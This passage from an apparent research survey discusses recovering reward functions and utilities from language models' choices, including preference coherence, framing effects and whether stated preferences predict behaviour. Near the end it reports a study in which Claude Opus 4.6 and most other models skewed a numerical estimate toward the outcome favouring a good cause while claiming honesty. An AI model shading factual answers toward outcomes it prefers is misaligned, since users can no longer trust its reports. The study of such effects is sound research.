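Auditors don't always need a unique reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits leads to the same result in the intended application. For example, an auditor doesn't need the prompt constant or the value of $\beta$ to tell whether training favoured a cautious answer to a particular question over a reckless one. *IR³* likewise aims only for a reward that explains how behaviour changed, and none of the theorems rules out finding one.

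But an explanation of past changes may not predict what a model will do next. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, note that rewards that explain the same demonstrations may lead to different policies in a new environment or under new constraints. Choosing which policy to deploy then requires a further criterion. An auditor who wants to predict behaviour on unfamiliar prompts should therefore check whether the other rewards that fit the data lead to the same prediction.

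Watching the agent in new environments can also reduce the ambiguity. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two sources. Representational ambiguity, which they consider superficial, comes from changes to the reward such as adding a constant. Experimental ambiguity comes from observing too few environments. They prove that an observer who can watch the agent in any environment needs only on the order of $\log(d/\epsilon)$ environments to identify a reward over $d$ states to within $\epsilon$.

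Binary search shows how so few environments can be enough. If the best state has a reward of 1 and the worst has a reward of 0, an agent's unknown reward for any other state lies between them. The agent is offered a choice between that state for certain and a gamble with equal chances of the best and worst states. Its choice shows whether the unknown reward is above or below 0.5. Setting the odds to the midpoint of the remaining range and repeating the test halves the range each time, so seven choices locate the reward to within 0.01. A single environment can offer a separate choice of this kind in many states at once.

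If an agent maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, an observer can recover its reward up to a constant by watching it act in two sufficiently different environments or under two different discount rates.

These results are harder to apply to ordinary text generation, where each step only appends a token to the text and there is little in the environment to vary. An auditor of a tool-using agent could change how reliable the tools are, which would separate the two rewards in the search example. A developer could also train the same base policy on the same reward with two values of $\beta$. If both runs reached their optimum, doubling $\beta$ should halve every log-ratio difference between two answers to a prompt. Any other pattern would show that at least one run had not reached its optimum, so the comparison tests the assumption behind the log-ratio method without requiring knowledge of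 the reward.

More environments help narrow down the reward only if it stays the same in all of them, as it does for Amin and Singh's agent. An auditor testing whether a model's preferences depend on the setting cannot assume this. If the reward can change freely with the environment, each new environment adds as many unknowns as observations. The auditor therefore has to decide which features the reward may depend on before extra environments can help.

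Testing an agent in more environments does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem either. An agent that competently pursues a reward behaves the same in every environment as one that reliably minimises the negative of that reward.

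## Whether a model has one set of preferences, several, or none

An auditor who combines choices from many settings assumes that the same preferences produced all of them. Several research groups have tested this assumption by asking models to choose between pairs of options and checking whether one ranking explains the answers. This method infers a reward from answers to direct questions about preference instead of from ordinary outputs. The inferred reward is a score for each option, which this literature calls a *utility*.

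Some groups find that large models have a single, fairly coherent ranking, while others find that one model's choices look like a combination of several rankings. Sceptics reply that small changes to the question alter the ranking, so it may not exist outside the experiment that measured it. As explained in the previous section, calling such a change an inconsistency requires deciding what the reward can leave out.

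### The evidence for a single ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting Earth. They showed pairs of these to 23 chat models of different sizes and asked which outcome each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They asked most questions ten times, swapped the order of the options, and combined the answers into an estimate of how often the model prefers one outcome to the other.

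Asking about all 124,750 possible pairs would be expensive. Their algorithm therefore starts with a random selection, fits a utility to each outcome, and then asks about pairs that have similar utilities and few comparisons so far. The fit uses a *random-utility model*, in which the value of each option varies from one question to the next and the chooser takes whichever is higher at the time. Here the value of outcome $o$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu(o)$ and variance $\sigma^2(o)$, which gives

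$$P(x \text{ beats } y)=\Phi(\Delta/s),\qquad \Delta=\mu(x)-\mu(y),\qquad s^2=\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)$$

The symbol $\Phi$ stands for the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the outcome with the higher mean wins 84% of the time. The formula is much like the Bradley–Terry model, except that each outcome has its own variance, so it can describe a language model whose choices are consistent for most outcomes and erratic for a few.

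Larger models fit this description better. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes is below 1%, compared with 25% if every preference had a random direction. The 25% arises because two of the eight possible patterns among three options are cycles. The fitted utilities also predict new choices more accurately in larger models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic.

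Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the ranking holds under superficial changes to the prompt. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they compared prompts in seven languages, added typos and odd capitalisation, rephrased the question, changed the option labels and inserted the question into long software-engineering logs. They report high correlations between the utilities in all conditions.

These measures are good at detecting a general ranking but poor at detecting exceptions to it. Cycles occur mostly among options of similar value, and few triples from such a varied list are that close in value. Predictive accuracy measures only whether the utilities identify the more frequent choice, so it treats a 55% preference and a 95% preference alike. Even when the utilities from two wordings correlate at 0.95, the wordings order about one pair of outcomes in ten differently, if utilities are normally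 distributed.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) looks for such exceptions with 100 "ladders", each a series of seven graded options. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct made 95.9% of the pairwise choices within these ladders correctly, but the study concludes that models get the general direction right without keeping the whole ladder in order. Both can be true because seven options form 21 pairs. If errors were independent, a model with 95.9% accuracy would get all 21 pairs right only about 41% of the time.

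### When a model always answers "A"

When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between \$3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose the money when the amount was \$10,000 and the car when it was \$1,000. They conclude that always answering "A" is a learned way to express indifference when the format doesn't allow a tie. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and this made the utilities fit much better across a wide range of models.

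A bias towards the first option would produce the same pattern, because it would decide only the close cases. Averaging choices would improve the fit there too, but it would also hide some real preferences. Suppose a preference adds 1 to the log odds of choosing an option, and position adds 3 if the option comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes second. The model then chooses the option 98% of the time when it is first and 12% when it is second. The average is 55%, which looks like near-indifference. Averaging the log odds instead gives $(4-2)/2=1$, which corresponds to choosing the option 73% of the time without the position bias. An auditor measuring the strength of a preference should therefore average log odds rather than choices.

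Randomising the order has the same limitation as averaging choices. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses the set-up of *Utility Engineering* for 12,500 comparisons among 500 concepts. It randomises the order and acknowledges that its error estimates do not correct for order effects.

### How several rankings can produce a cycle

A group of people can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members does. Suppose the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, each from best to worst, are equally common in a group. Then two thirds of the group prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses an example with the same frequencies to show why data from several people may not fit a Bradley–Terry model even if each person is consistent.

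*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) proposes that a single language model's choices combine rankings in this way. Pretraining text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values, and many annotators contribute to later training. A model might therefore answer from different viewpoints on different occasions.

As with the cycle in the first section, a single Bradley–Terry fit to the three-ranking example gives equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. The best-fitting scores make each option's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number, and every option here wins half of its comparisons. With 100 choices for each pair, a likelihood-ratio test rejects this fit, with a statistic of 34, far above the usual threshold of 3.8. The average loss alone doesn't make the fit look especially bad, since it is 1 bit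 per choice, compared with 0.92 bits for the true probabilities.

### Testing for any single ranking

Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities is larger, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each of these four tasks had 50 items, and the researchers presented every pair in both orders under four prompts.

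Their first test does not assume the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose each item has one score $\theta$, and the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is $f(\theta_i-\theta_j)$, where the *link function* $f$ can be any function that never decreases. If $\theta_i \ge \theta_j \ge \theta_k$, the gap between $i$ and $k$ is at least as large as either of the other two gaps. It follows that

$$p_{ik}\;\ge\;\max(p_{ij},\,p_{jk})$$

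This condition is called *strong stochastic transitivity*. In the three-ranking example, A beats B two thirds of the time and B beats C two thirds of the time, so A should beat C at least two thirds of the time. It actually beats C one third of the time, a shortfall of one third.

Random sampling also produces some shortfalls. To allow for this, Chawla and colleagues ranked the items by average win rate, fitted a non-decreasing curve that predicts each choice from the difference in win rates, and simulated 1,000 data sets from the curve. The observed shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones for every model and task, even when they used only answers to one prompt in one order. The typical excess ranged from 0.026 to 0.092 on the moral dilemmas and from 0.0002 to 0.063 on the cities, so some of the violations are far too small to matter in practice.

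A violation of strong stochastic transitivity rules out a single ranking only if every item is equally noisy, but Mazeika and colleagues' model gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have mean values of 1.1, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. B beats C 92% of the time, but A beats C only 64% of the time because A's value varies much more. This violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the means form a single ranking.

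A cycle of majority preferences is harder to dismiss, because independent noise cannot produce one, whatever the variances. Chawla and colleagues give an example from GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

The labels may also distort the results. Chawla and colleagues labelled the items with random letters to avoid a bias towards "A", but their printed algorithm assigns each pair its two letters once and keeps them for every prompt and both orders. If a model favours the letter K over T, the item labelled K has an advantage in every answer about that pair. Three equally attractive items could then form a cycle a quarter of the time. Chawla and colleagues say that their results hold after controlling for label bias, but the follow-up tests in their appendix fix only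 the prompt and the order. If their code matches the printed algorithm, repeating the experiment with new letters for every question would show how much of the effect comes from labels.

### The mixture model

Chawla and colleagues then fit a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. On each question, the model is assumed to pick one of several score lists at random, choosing list $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. It then prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability

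$$p_{ij}^{(k)}=\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})$$

The parameter $\alpha_k$ is the chance that the model ignores the scores and flips a coin, which allows for models that decline to choose and say they are picking at random. The fit allows up to five lists, with a prior that favours fewer. The team summarises the result with an effective number of rankings, $\exp(-\sum_k \pi_k\log\pi_k)$, which is 1 if one list has all the weight and 3 if three lists share it equally.

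| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

An asterisk marks a fit the authors flag as unreliable. To check that the extra lists do more than fit noise, they left out a fifth of the item pairs at a time and predicted the missing choices. In most cases the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas.

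However, a mixture of rankings cannot explain all the violations. In eight of the 28 combinations, the effective number of rankings is 1.00, even though the earlier test rejected a single ranking in all eight. These include OLMo 3 7B's choices about half-lives, which have one of the five largest violations. Something else must cause the violations in these cases, and it could be unequal noise or the letter labels.

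High counts are also uncertain. Three are above 4.4, close to the limit of five, and in tests on artificial data the method recovered up to four rankings well but was less accurate with five. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated across items, and that no independent evidence yet confirms the rankings they infer.

### The Moral Machine case

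The moral dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should hit. Describing the human choices also took a mixture of three rankings. One that protects children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of the choices, one that sacrifices both groups to protect doctors and executives accounted for 26%, and a third accounted for 15%.

Gemma 4 31B had one ranking, which had a correlation of 0.68 with the most common human ranking. Both favored protecting children and pregnant women. Gemma 3 12B had about two rankings, and neither matched the main human ones. Under its second ranking, the model spared a pregnant woman but sacrificed a child in a stroller. Although the two models are related, their overall rankings had a correlation of only 0.06.

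A mixture can therefore show differences between models that are lost in an average. For example, Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B have similar overall rankings, but some of their separate rankings differ. An auditor who compared only the averages might conclude that training had given both models the same values.

The factual tasks show that a model can have more than one ranking without having more than one set of values. Denver is the 19th largest US city by population. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it third in two of its rankings, which together had 41% of the weight, and 41st in its main ranking. Of the triples that included Denver, 13.8% violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% of all triples. The model presumably has no preference about Denver's population, so the inconsistency looks like confused recall. Unstable moral choices could have a similar cause, such as uncertainty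 about what a description means.

### Preferences that change with the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, question whether the preferences in such studies belong to the model. They tested methods for measuring cultural values on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one experiment, they gave the models 180 survey questions, reversed the order of the answer scale, and switched between numbered and full-text answers. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in human answers, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

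They also tested preferences indirectly, by having the models rate 600 pairs of cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The table shows how four changes to the procedure affected the ratings on six cultural dimensions.

| Change | Range of effect sizes | Dimensions with $p<0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing letters or rating each separately | 0.025–0.168 | 3 |
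| Scale with 4, 5 or 6 points | 0.031–0.088 | 4 |
| Role of hiring manager, job applicant or career coach | 0.064–0.367 | 3 |
| Giving reasons before the rating, or not | 0.015–0.770 | 3 |

The effect sizes for the first and last rows are hard to interpret because the printed formula multiplies each condition's average by that condition's share of the sample before subtracting. This halves the difference between the averages when the groups are equal in size, and can produce a difference where there is none when they are not. The significance tests are more reliable because they keep the group sizes fixed.

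These results are compatible with the high correlations in *Utility Engineering*. A shift that affects all options equally doesn't change a correlation, but Khan and colleagues measure shifts in the average answer. Some of the changes they make may also be relevant to the answer. For example, a model that writes out its reasons might account for something it would otherwise have missed, which could improve its rating.

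Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's forced choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In their most direct challenge to this work, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that added a neutral answer, it chose "no preference" in every comparison.

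Khan and colleagues conclude that models largely construct their answers in response to the format. But the neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o is impartial, because training may have taught it that this is the proper thing to say about human lives. If GPT-4o were indifferent, it should also have split its forced choices evenly, and it did not. A better test would keep the neutral option but make the numbers of lives unequal. GPT-4o should then choose to save ten Americans over one Japanese person if it values all lives equally, but be close to indifferent if the ten-to-one exchange rate is right.

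The values a model expresses can also depend on the length of its answer. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only weak correlations between the values behind models' short decisions on everyday dilemmas and those they expressed in longer arguments. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) found that models were somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers than in multiple-choice ones. A utility fitted to one-letter answers may therefore predict a model's longer answers poorly, and how well it predicts actions is a separate question.

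### Stable order, unstable odds

Economists have long had tests for whether choices come from stable preferences. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, applied several of them to 12 models that chose between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, and the model answered with a single letter.

The log odds of "A" against "B" are the difference between the model's logits for the two letters. A choice within one prompt automatically fits the Bradley–Terry formula, so the test is whether a portfolio keeps the same score when it appears in another prompt. Buchanan and Foster read the logits directly from the open-weight models and estimated probabilities for most of the proprietary ones from repeated answers. For most tests, they swapped the labels and averaged the log odds, which removes a constant position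 bias.

Nine of the 12 models ranked at least 98% of the relevant triples transitively. All 12 also passed a continuity test, which gradually turns a portfolio the model ranks below a reference into one it ranks above it, and checks that the preference switches somewhere along the way. These results support a single ranking, but the portfolios differ in only two numbers, so a simple rule that trades return against risk would be enough to pass.

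The models did worse on two other tests, each with a perfect score of 1. In the first, both labels referred to identical portfolios, so the models should have been equally likely to choose either label. The second added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the original two. Nobody who likes return and dislikes risk would choose it. By the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, adding it should therefore not change the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other.

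| Model | Transitivity | Identical options | Stable odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |

The scores in the last two columns equal $2/(1+e^{|d|})$, where $d$ is the unwanted log odds. A score of 0.5 for stable odds means the third portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of 3. GPT-4o's score corresponds to a factor of 5.6.

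Buchanan and Foster's estimates suggest that the position bias can have economic consequences, although they say it has none, because it appears only when the portfolios are identical. Qwen 3 14B scored 0.001 with identical options, which corresponds to log odds of about 7.6. An extra percentage point of expected return adds about 0.63 to the log odds for this model. If the bias is equally large for other pairs, as their correction assumes, being in the favoured position is worth about 12 percentage points of return.

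Comparisons between models also need care, because some models' logits respond more strongly to everything. Gemma 4 31B has the worst score for stable odds and Llama 3.1 8B the best. But relative to how strongly each model responds to return, the third portfolio had a smaller effect on Gemma (equivalent to about 1.8 percentage points of return) than on Llama (about 4.1).

This instability suggests that scores depend on which options appear together. Several stable rankings would not explain it. If every ranking puts the inferior portfolio last, adding that portfolio takes no choices away from the other two, so the odds between them stay the same. But models with a strong position bias tended to have the least stable odds, so part of the effect may be position bias that the correction for three-option menus did not remove.

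Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not. So in an audit of the same kind of choice, the direction of a fitted preference is more trustworthy than its size.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

For three options, an auditor can add up the fractions of the time that the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of these preferences, so the sum for any mixture of rankings is at most 2. A mixture of ABC, BCA and CAB reaches exactly 2. The cycle in the first section, where each preference holds 80% of the time, has a sum of 2.4, so no mixture of rankings could produce it if the ranking is chosen independently of the question.

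| Pattern in the choices | One ranking, equal noise | One ranking, unequal noise | Several rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats C less often than B does, though A usually beats B and B usually beats C | No | Possible | Possible |
| Majority cycle with a sum of 2 or less | No | No | Possible |
| Majority cycle with a sum above 2 | No | No | No |

The frequencies must come from enough samples to rule out chance, with new labels in each prompt. An auditor should also repeat the comparison with a different wording or an extra option. The frequencies should stay the same under a fixed ranking or a fixed mixture, but may change if the preferences depend on the question.

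Asking the model for complete rankings would test the mixture more directly. In the three-ranking example, it should produce ABC, BCA and CAB about a third of the time each, and never the other three orders. To support the mixture, the proportions have to match those inferred from separate pairwise choices. The absence of cycles within each answer is not evidence, because a complete ranking cannot contain one.

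### Comparisons before and after RLHF

These tests can show where an inconsistency came from only if someone applies them before and after RLHF. Mazeika, Chawla, Khan, Buchanan and their colleagues all measured the preferences of finished models. Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two target levels of risk aversion, and report that its choices closely matched them. This shows that training can change a preference, but they did not use RLHF.

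Other studies come closer by comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions, but their results differ. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* reports that base models were generally more consistent. The fine-tuned version of Llama 3, for instance, was about 60% more inconsistent across questions on the same topic, although more consistent across paraphrases. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* finds that alignment training brought models' short and long answers closer together.

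*DailyDilemmas* (2024) also compared base and fine-tuned models, but looked at which values they favoured. In Llama 3 70B, fine-tuning increased the preference for positive emotions and left cultural values almost unchanged.

These comparisons do not isolate RLHF. Fine-tuned models have usually also learned from written examples of good answers, and developers may have used other methods too. For example, the developers of Gemma 2 9B, one of the models in the study of answer length, aligned it by combining RLHF with merging several models. The questions can also differ between base and fine-tuned models, since the original *DailyDilemmas* prompt did not work on base models. Some measures would also count a base model that answers almost at random as consistent, because it will give similar proportions of each answer under every wording.

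Researchers therefore cannot yet attribute inconsistent preferences to RLHF. The inconsistencies could come from pretraining, other fine-tuning or the way researchers asked the question. A developer could test whether RLHF is the cause by saving the model immediately before and after RLHF and giving both versions the same options, wordings, orders and labels.

The comparison would also have to allow for RLHF making a model more decisive. If training doubled all of a model's log odds, a stable-odds score of 0.54 would fall to 0.24, even though the extra option's effect would be no larger relative to the model's other preferences.

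## Whether fitted preferences predict what a model does

A utility function fitted to a model's choices between described outcomes can predict the model's answers to similar questions. Researchers disagree about whether it also predicts other behavior. For example, a model that ranks lives in one country above lives in another might also do better work for people in the first country. But the ranking may only describe how the model answers such questions, in which case an auditor who treats it as the model's objective will worry about the wrong problems.

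### Offering models the outcomes they prefer

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests this by using preferred outcomes as rewards. The researchers had fitted utilities that predicted seven models' choices well in four domains: the religion of people saved, the country of people saved, animals saved, and political policies. They then entered each model in competitions to write essays, grant-proposal abstracts and reports on technical incidents, or to translate Chinese passages. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won.

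Each test compared two texts by the same model on the same task. One prompt offered an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and the other offered one from the bottom third of the same domain. Three other language models judged the texts in both orders, without seeing the offered outcomes, and the majority verdict determined the winner. The researchers ran 8,400 such comparisons and left ties out of the win rates. They also changed other parts of the prompt to check that the judges could detect a difference in quality.

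| Prompt for the first text | Prompt for the second text | Wins for the first text (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) |
| Added plea to do well | No plea | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) |
| "World-class" at the task | "Skilled" at the task | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) |

The plea significantly improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the preferred outcome did so in none. The researchers conclude that fitted utilities are not desires that motivate a model the way similar preferences would motivate an animal, and that preferences that look misaligned are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. They did not test the latest frontier models, and they note that such desires could appear in other settings.

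In the domains about saving lives, the outcomes differed in how many people they saved as well as which group those people belonged to. In the religion domain, for example, GPT-5.4 mini's three favourite outcomes each save 1,000 people and its three least favourite each save one. This makes the result more striking, since a model that cared at all about saving lives should have responded. But it also means the experiment did not isolate the favouritism between groups that made the utilities look worrying.

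### Why the incentives might have failed

There are at least four possible explanations. Judged quality may be too coarse a measure of effort, or the models may not have believed in the prize or been able to do anything to win it. Their stated choices may have had no motive behind them. Or the models may have had different preferences when writing than when answering questions.

The controls rule out a large effect that the judges missed. The top of the confidence interval, 53.6%, is about an eighth as far from 50% as the result for the plea. A small effect is still possible, because the judges picked a winner in only 3,865 of the 8,400 comparisons. Grant abstracts were 4.7 words longer on average when the prompt offered a preferred outcome and 14.4 words longer after the plea. The smaller difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The tenth of pairs with the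 widest utility gaps also had the highest win rate, at 57.3%, but there was no significant trend across all pairs. Repeating the test with only the most extreme outcomes would show whether there is an effect.

The models wrote better when urged to, so they had not already been doing their best. This also answers the objection that a language model would do its best for any prize because effort is no burden to it. The result was much the same when the researchers turned on reasoning for the essays, which gave the models time to think about the prize.

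It is harder to rule out that the models doubted the sponsor would pay. The researchers do not report asking them whether they expected it to. The prompts also told the models to focus solely on the topic, which an obedient model could read as an instruction to disregard the prize. The models wrote worse when the outcome was harmful, so they did not ignore the prize completely. But the worse writing could be a mild form of refusal, which a model might learn in safety training without believing that any sponsor exists.

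Utilities might affect writing quality only when a model would rather prevent the outcome. In the domains about saving lives, even the less preferred outcome is good, so a model has no reason to write badly. The policy domain is some evidence against this explanation, because its low-ranked outcomes included a nationwide abortion ban and a wider utility gap did not significantly help there either. A better test would fit utilities to the harmful outcomes too and check whether they predict how much the writing deteriorates.

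### Cases where stated preferences do predict behaviour

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences can affect their answers even when the user has asked for neutrality. They had models rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100 and, in separate conversations, choose at random between two of the activities for a group of friends. GPT-5.5 tended to choose the activity it had rated higher, with a correlation of 0.82 between an activity's rating and how often the model chose it.

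The correlation fell to 0.53 when GPT-5.5 could read a clock to help it choose at random. It often decided how to turn the time into a choice only after seeing the time, so its preferences could influence the result. With a coin-flipping tool, where heads naturally means the first option, the correlation was 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their maximum reasoning setting. How well a stated preference predicts behaviour therefore depends on the model and on how much freedom the task gives it.

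In an exploratory experiment that measured effort more directly, Betley and colleagues asked models to send bitcoin to various recipients with a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts before each model gave up. Models made more attempts for recipients they had rated more highly, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But with only about 15 recipients, a correlation has to be around 0.5 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, so only Claude's result is clear. A model might also give up early because it suspects that the transfer is a bad idea for the user. In the leisure experiment, the models' own preferences usually predicted their picks better than their ratings of what would be good for the user, but the two sets of ratings were too similar to rule out that the models were picking what they thought was good for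 the user.

Another of their experiments resembles the writing competition. A user asks how many spots all living giraffes have in total, and mentions a bet that sends money to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. In one run, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, revised its assumptions several times while insisting that it was being honest, and answered 36 million. Most models' estimates shifted towards the good cause to some degree.

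The giraffe bet gives a model direct control, because the number it writes determines where the money goes. In the writing competition, better work only improves its chances against unseen rivals. This difference could explain why only the bet had an effect, but the experiments also differ in other ways. None of the Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 models in Betley and colleagues' experiments took part in the writing competition. Betley and colleagues also inferred the preference for good causes from the models' estimates, not from separate choices.

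Earlier work by Slama and colleagues (2026) found a similar split. According to *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

These results are evidence against the claim that stated preferences never influence behaviour, but they don't show that the seven models' fitted utilities influence what those models do. Running the giraffe bet on those models could test this, with a high-ranked outcome on one side of the threshold and a low-ranked one on the other. If the models' estimates still didn't change, lack of control over the outcome could not be the reason.

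### Stated and revealed costs in medical decisions

An auditor can also ask a model how it weighs different outcomes and compare its answer with its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this with medical cases. For each case, they asked for the probability $p$ that the patient had a condition. Separately, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. A false positive costs $c_{FP}$, a false negative costs $c_{FN}$ and deferring costs $c_D$, so the expected costs are

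$$\text{diagnose: } c_{FP}(1-p), \qquad \text{rule out: } c_{FN}\,p, \qquad \text{defer: } c_D$$

The team fitted the penalties that best explained the decisions, assuming that the model usually but not always takes the action with the lowest expected penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false positive and 0.5 for deferring. A model whose stated penalty for a false negative is 10 should rule out the condition only when its probability $p$ is below 5%. If the model does so whenever $p$ is below 25%, its decisions imply a penalty of only 2. The models in the study often stated higher penalties than their decisions implied.

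The table shows how often a model chose the lowest-cost decision under each set of costs. For the last column, the team added the probability the model had given earlier to the prompt and refitted the costs.

| Model | Stated costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
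| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to the same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some conditions, and any cost function that assigns a low cost to deferring would match that. Llama's stated costs did nearly as well as the fitted ones (60.4%) when the team asked about a specific case instead of the general task. For the other three models, the fitted costs still described the decisions much better.

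However, fitted costs can change with the prompt. When the prompt included the model's own probability, the models deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen, although they had received no new evidence about the patient. The models' preferences may have changed. Alternatively, the probability a model reports may not be the one behind its original decision, in which case the first set of costs was wrong. The team found that adding random noise to the probabilities barely changed the costs, but this does not test for a consistent difference between the reported probability and the one the model used.

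The change matters for prediction. Yamin and colleagues used the original costs to predict how much each model's decisions would improve if the prompt included accurate probabilities. The predictions correlated at −0.26 with the actual improvements. The correlation rose to 0.75 when they refitted the costs to decisions made with the new prompt, but those were the decisions they wanted to predict.

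Models' shopping choices also depend on context. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that every model chose a premium option more often when the prompt implied that the purchase was for pleasure rather than practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal purchase more than tripled the rate of premium choices, and paying with a gift card instead of a bank account raised it by 36%. Wanting a special treat is a good reason to choose something better, but it is less clear that the payment method should affect the choice.

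Context-dependent preferences could therefore explain the failed incentives too. To check, the researchers could ask a model to choose between the two outcomes during the writing task. If it still preferred the same outcome but wrote no better when offered it, a change of preference would not explain the failure.

### Preferences that carry over between games

A model may also fail to act on a preference because it plans badly. Suppose a player who shares money in a game loses 2 points now and gains 3 in the next round. A player who gives later points half weight values the gain at 1.5 and keeps the money. An observer who assumes the player weighs both rounds equally would wrongly conclude that the player objects to sharing.

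*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tries to estimate preferences and planning together. Its utility function covers the player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Separate parameters represent discounting the future, looking only one step ahead, repeating the last action and choosing carelessly. This makes some progress on Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, but only by assuming that these few kinds of error are enough to describe how the model falls short of its preferences.

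The team gave models 24 personas and had them play three games about contributing to a common good or sharing a limited resource. They also gave the models 15 standard tests of economic preferences. Preferences fitted to the tests did not consistently predict play in the games, but a model fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others. An auditor who wants to predict behaviour in a task may therefore learn more from a related task than from standard preference tests.

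This does not necessarily mean that the models carried stable values from game to game, because a tendency to repeat the last action would also help predict play in every game if the auditor carried that parameter over. The prompts assigned the personas, so the preferences come at least partly from instructions, and the results are weak evidence of what training instilled.

### A model of polite speech

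*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* fits preferences to what a model would say. The researchers borrowed a theory of how people balance honesty and kindness. In one scenario, someone asks what an expert thought of their cake, and the expert's real opinion is between one and five stars. The model chooses among eight remarks, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The theory gives the probability of remark $u$ when the real opinion is $s$ as

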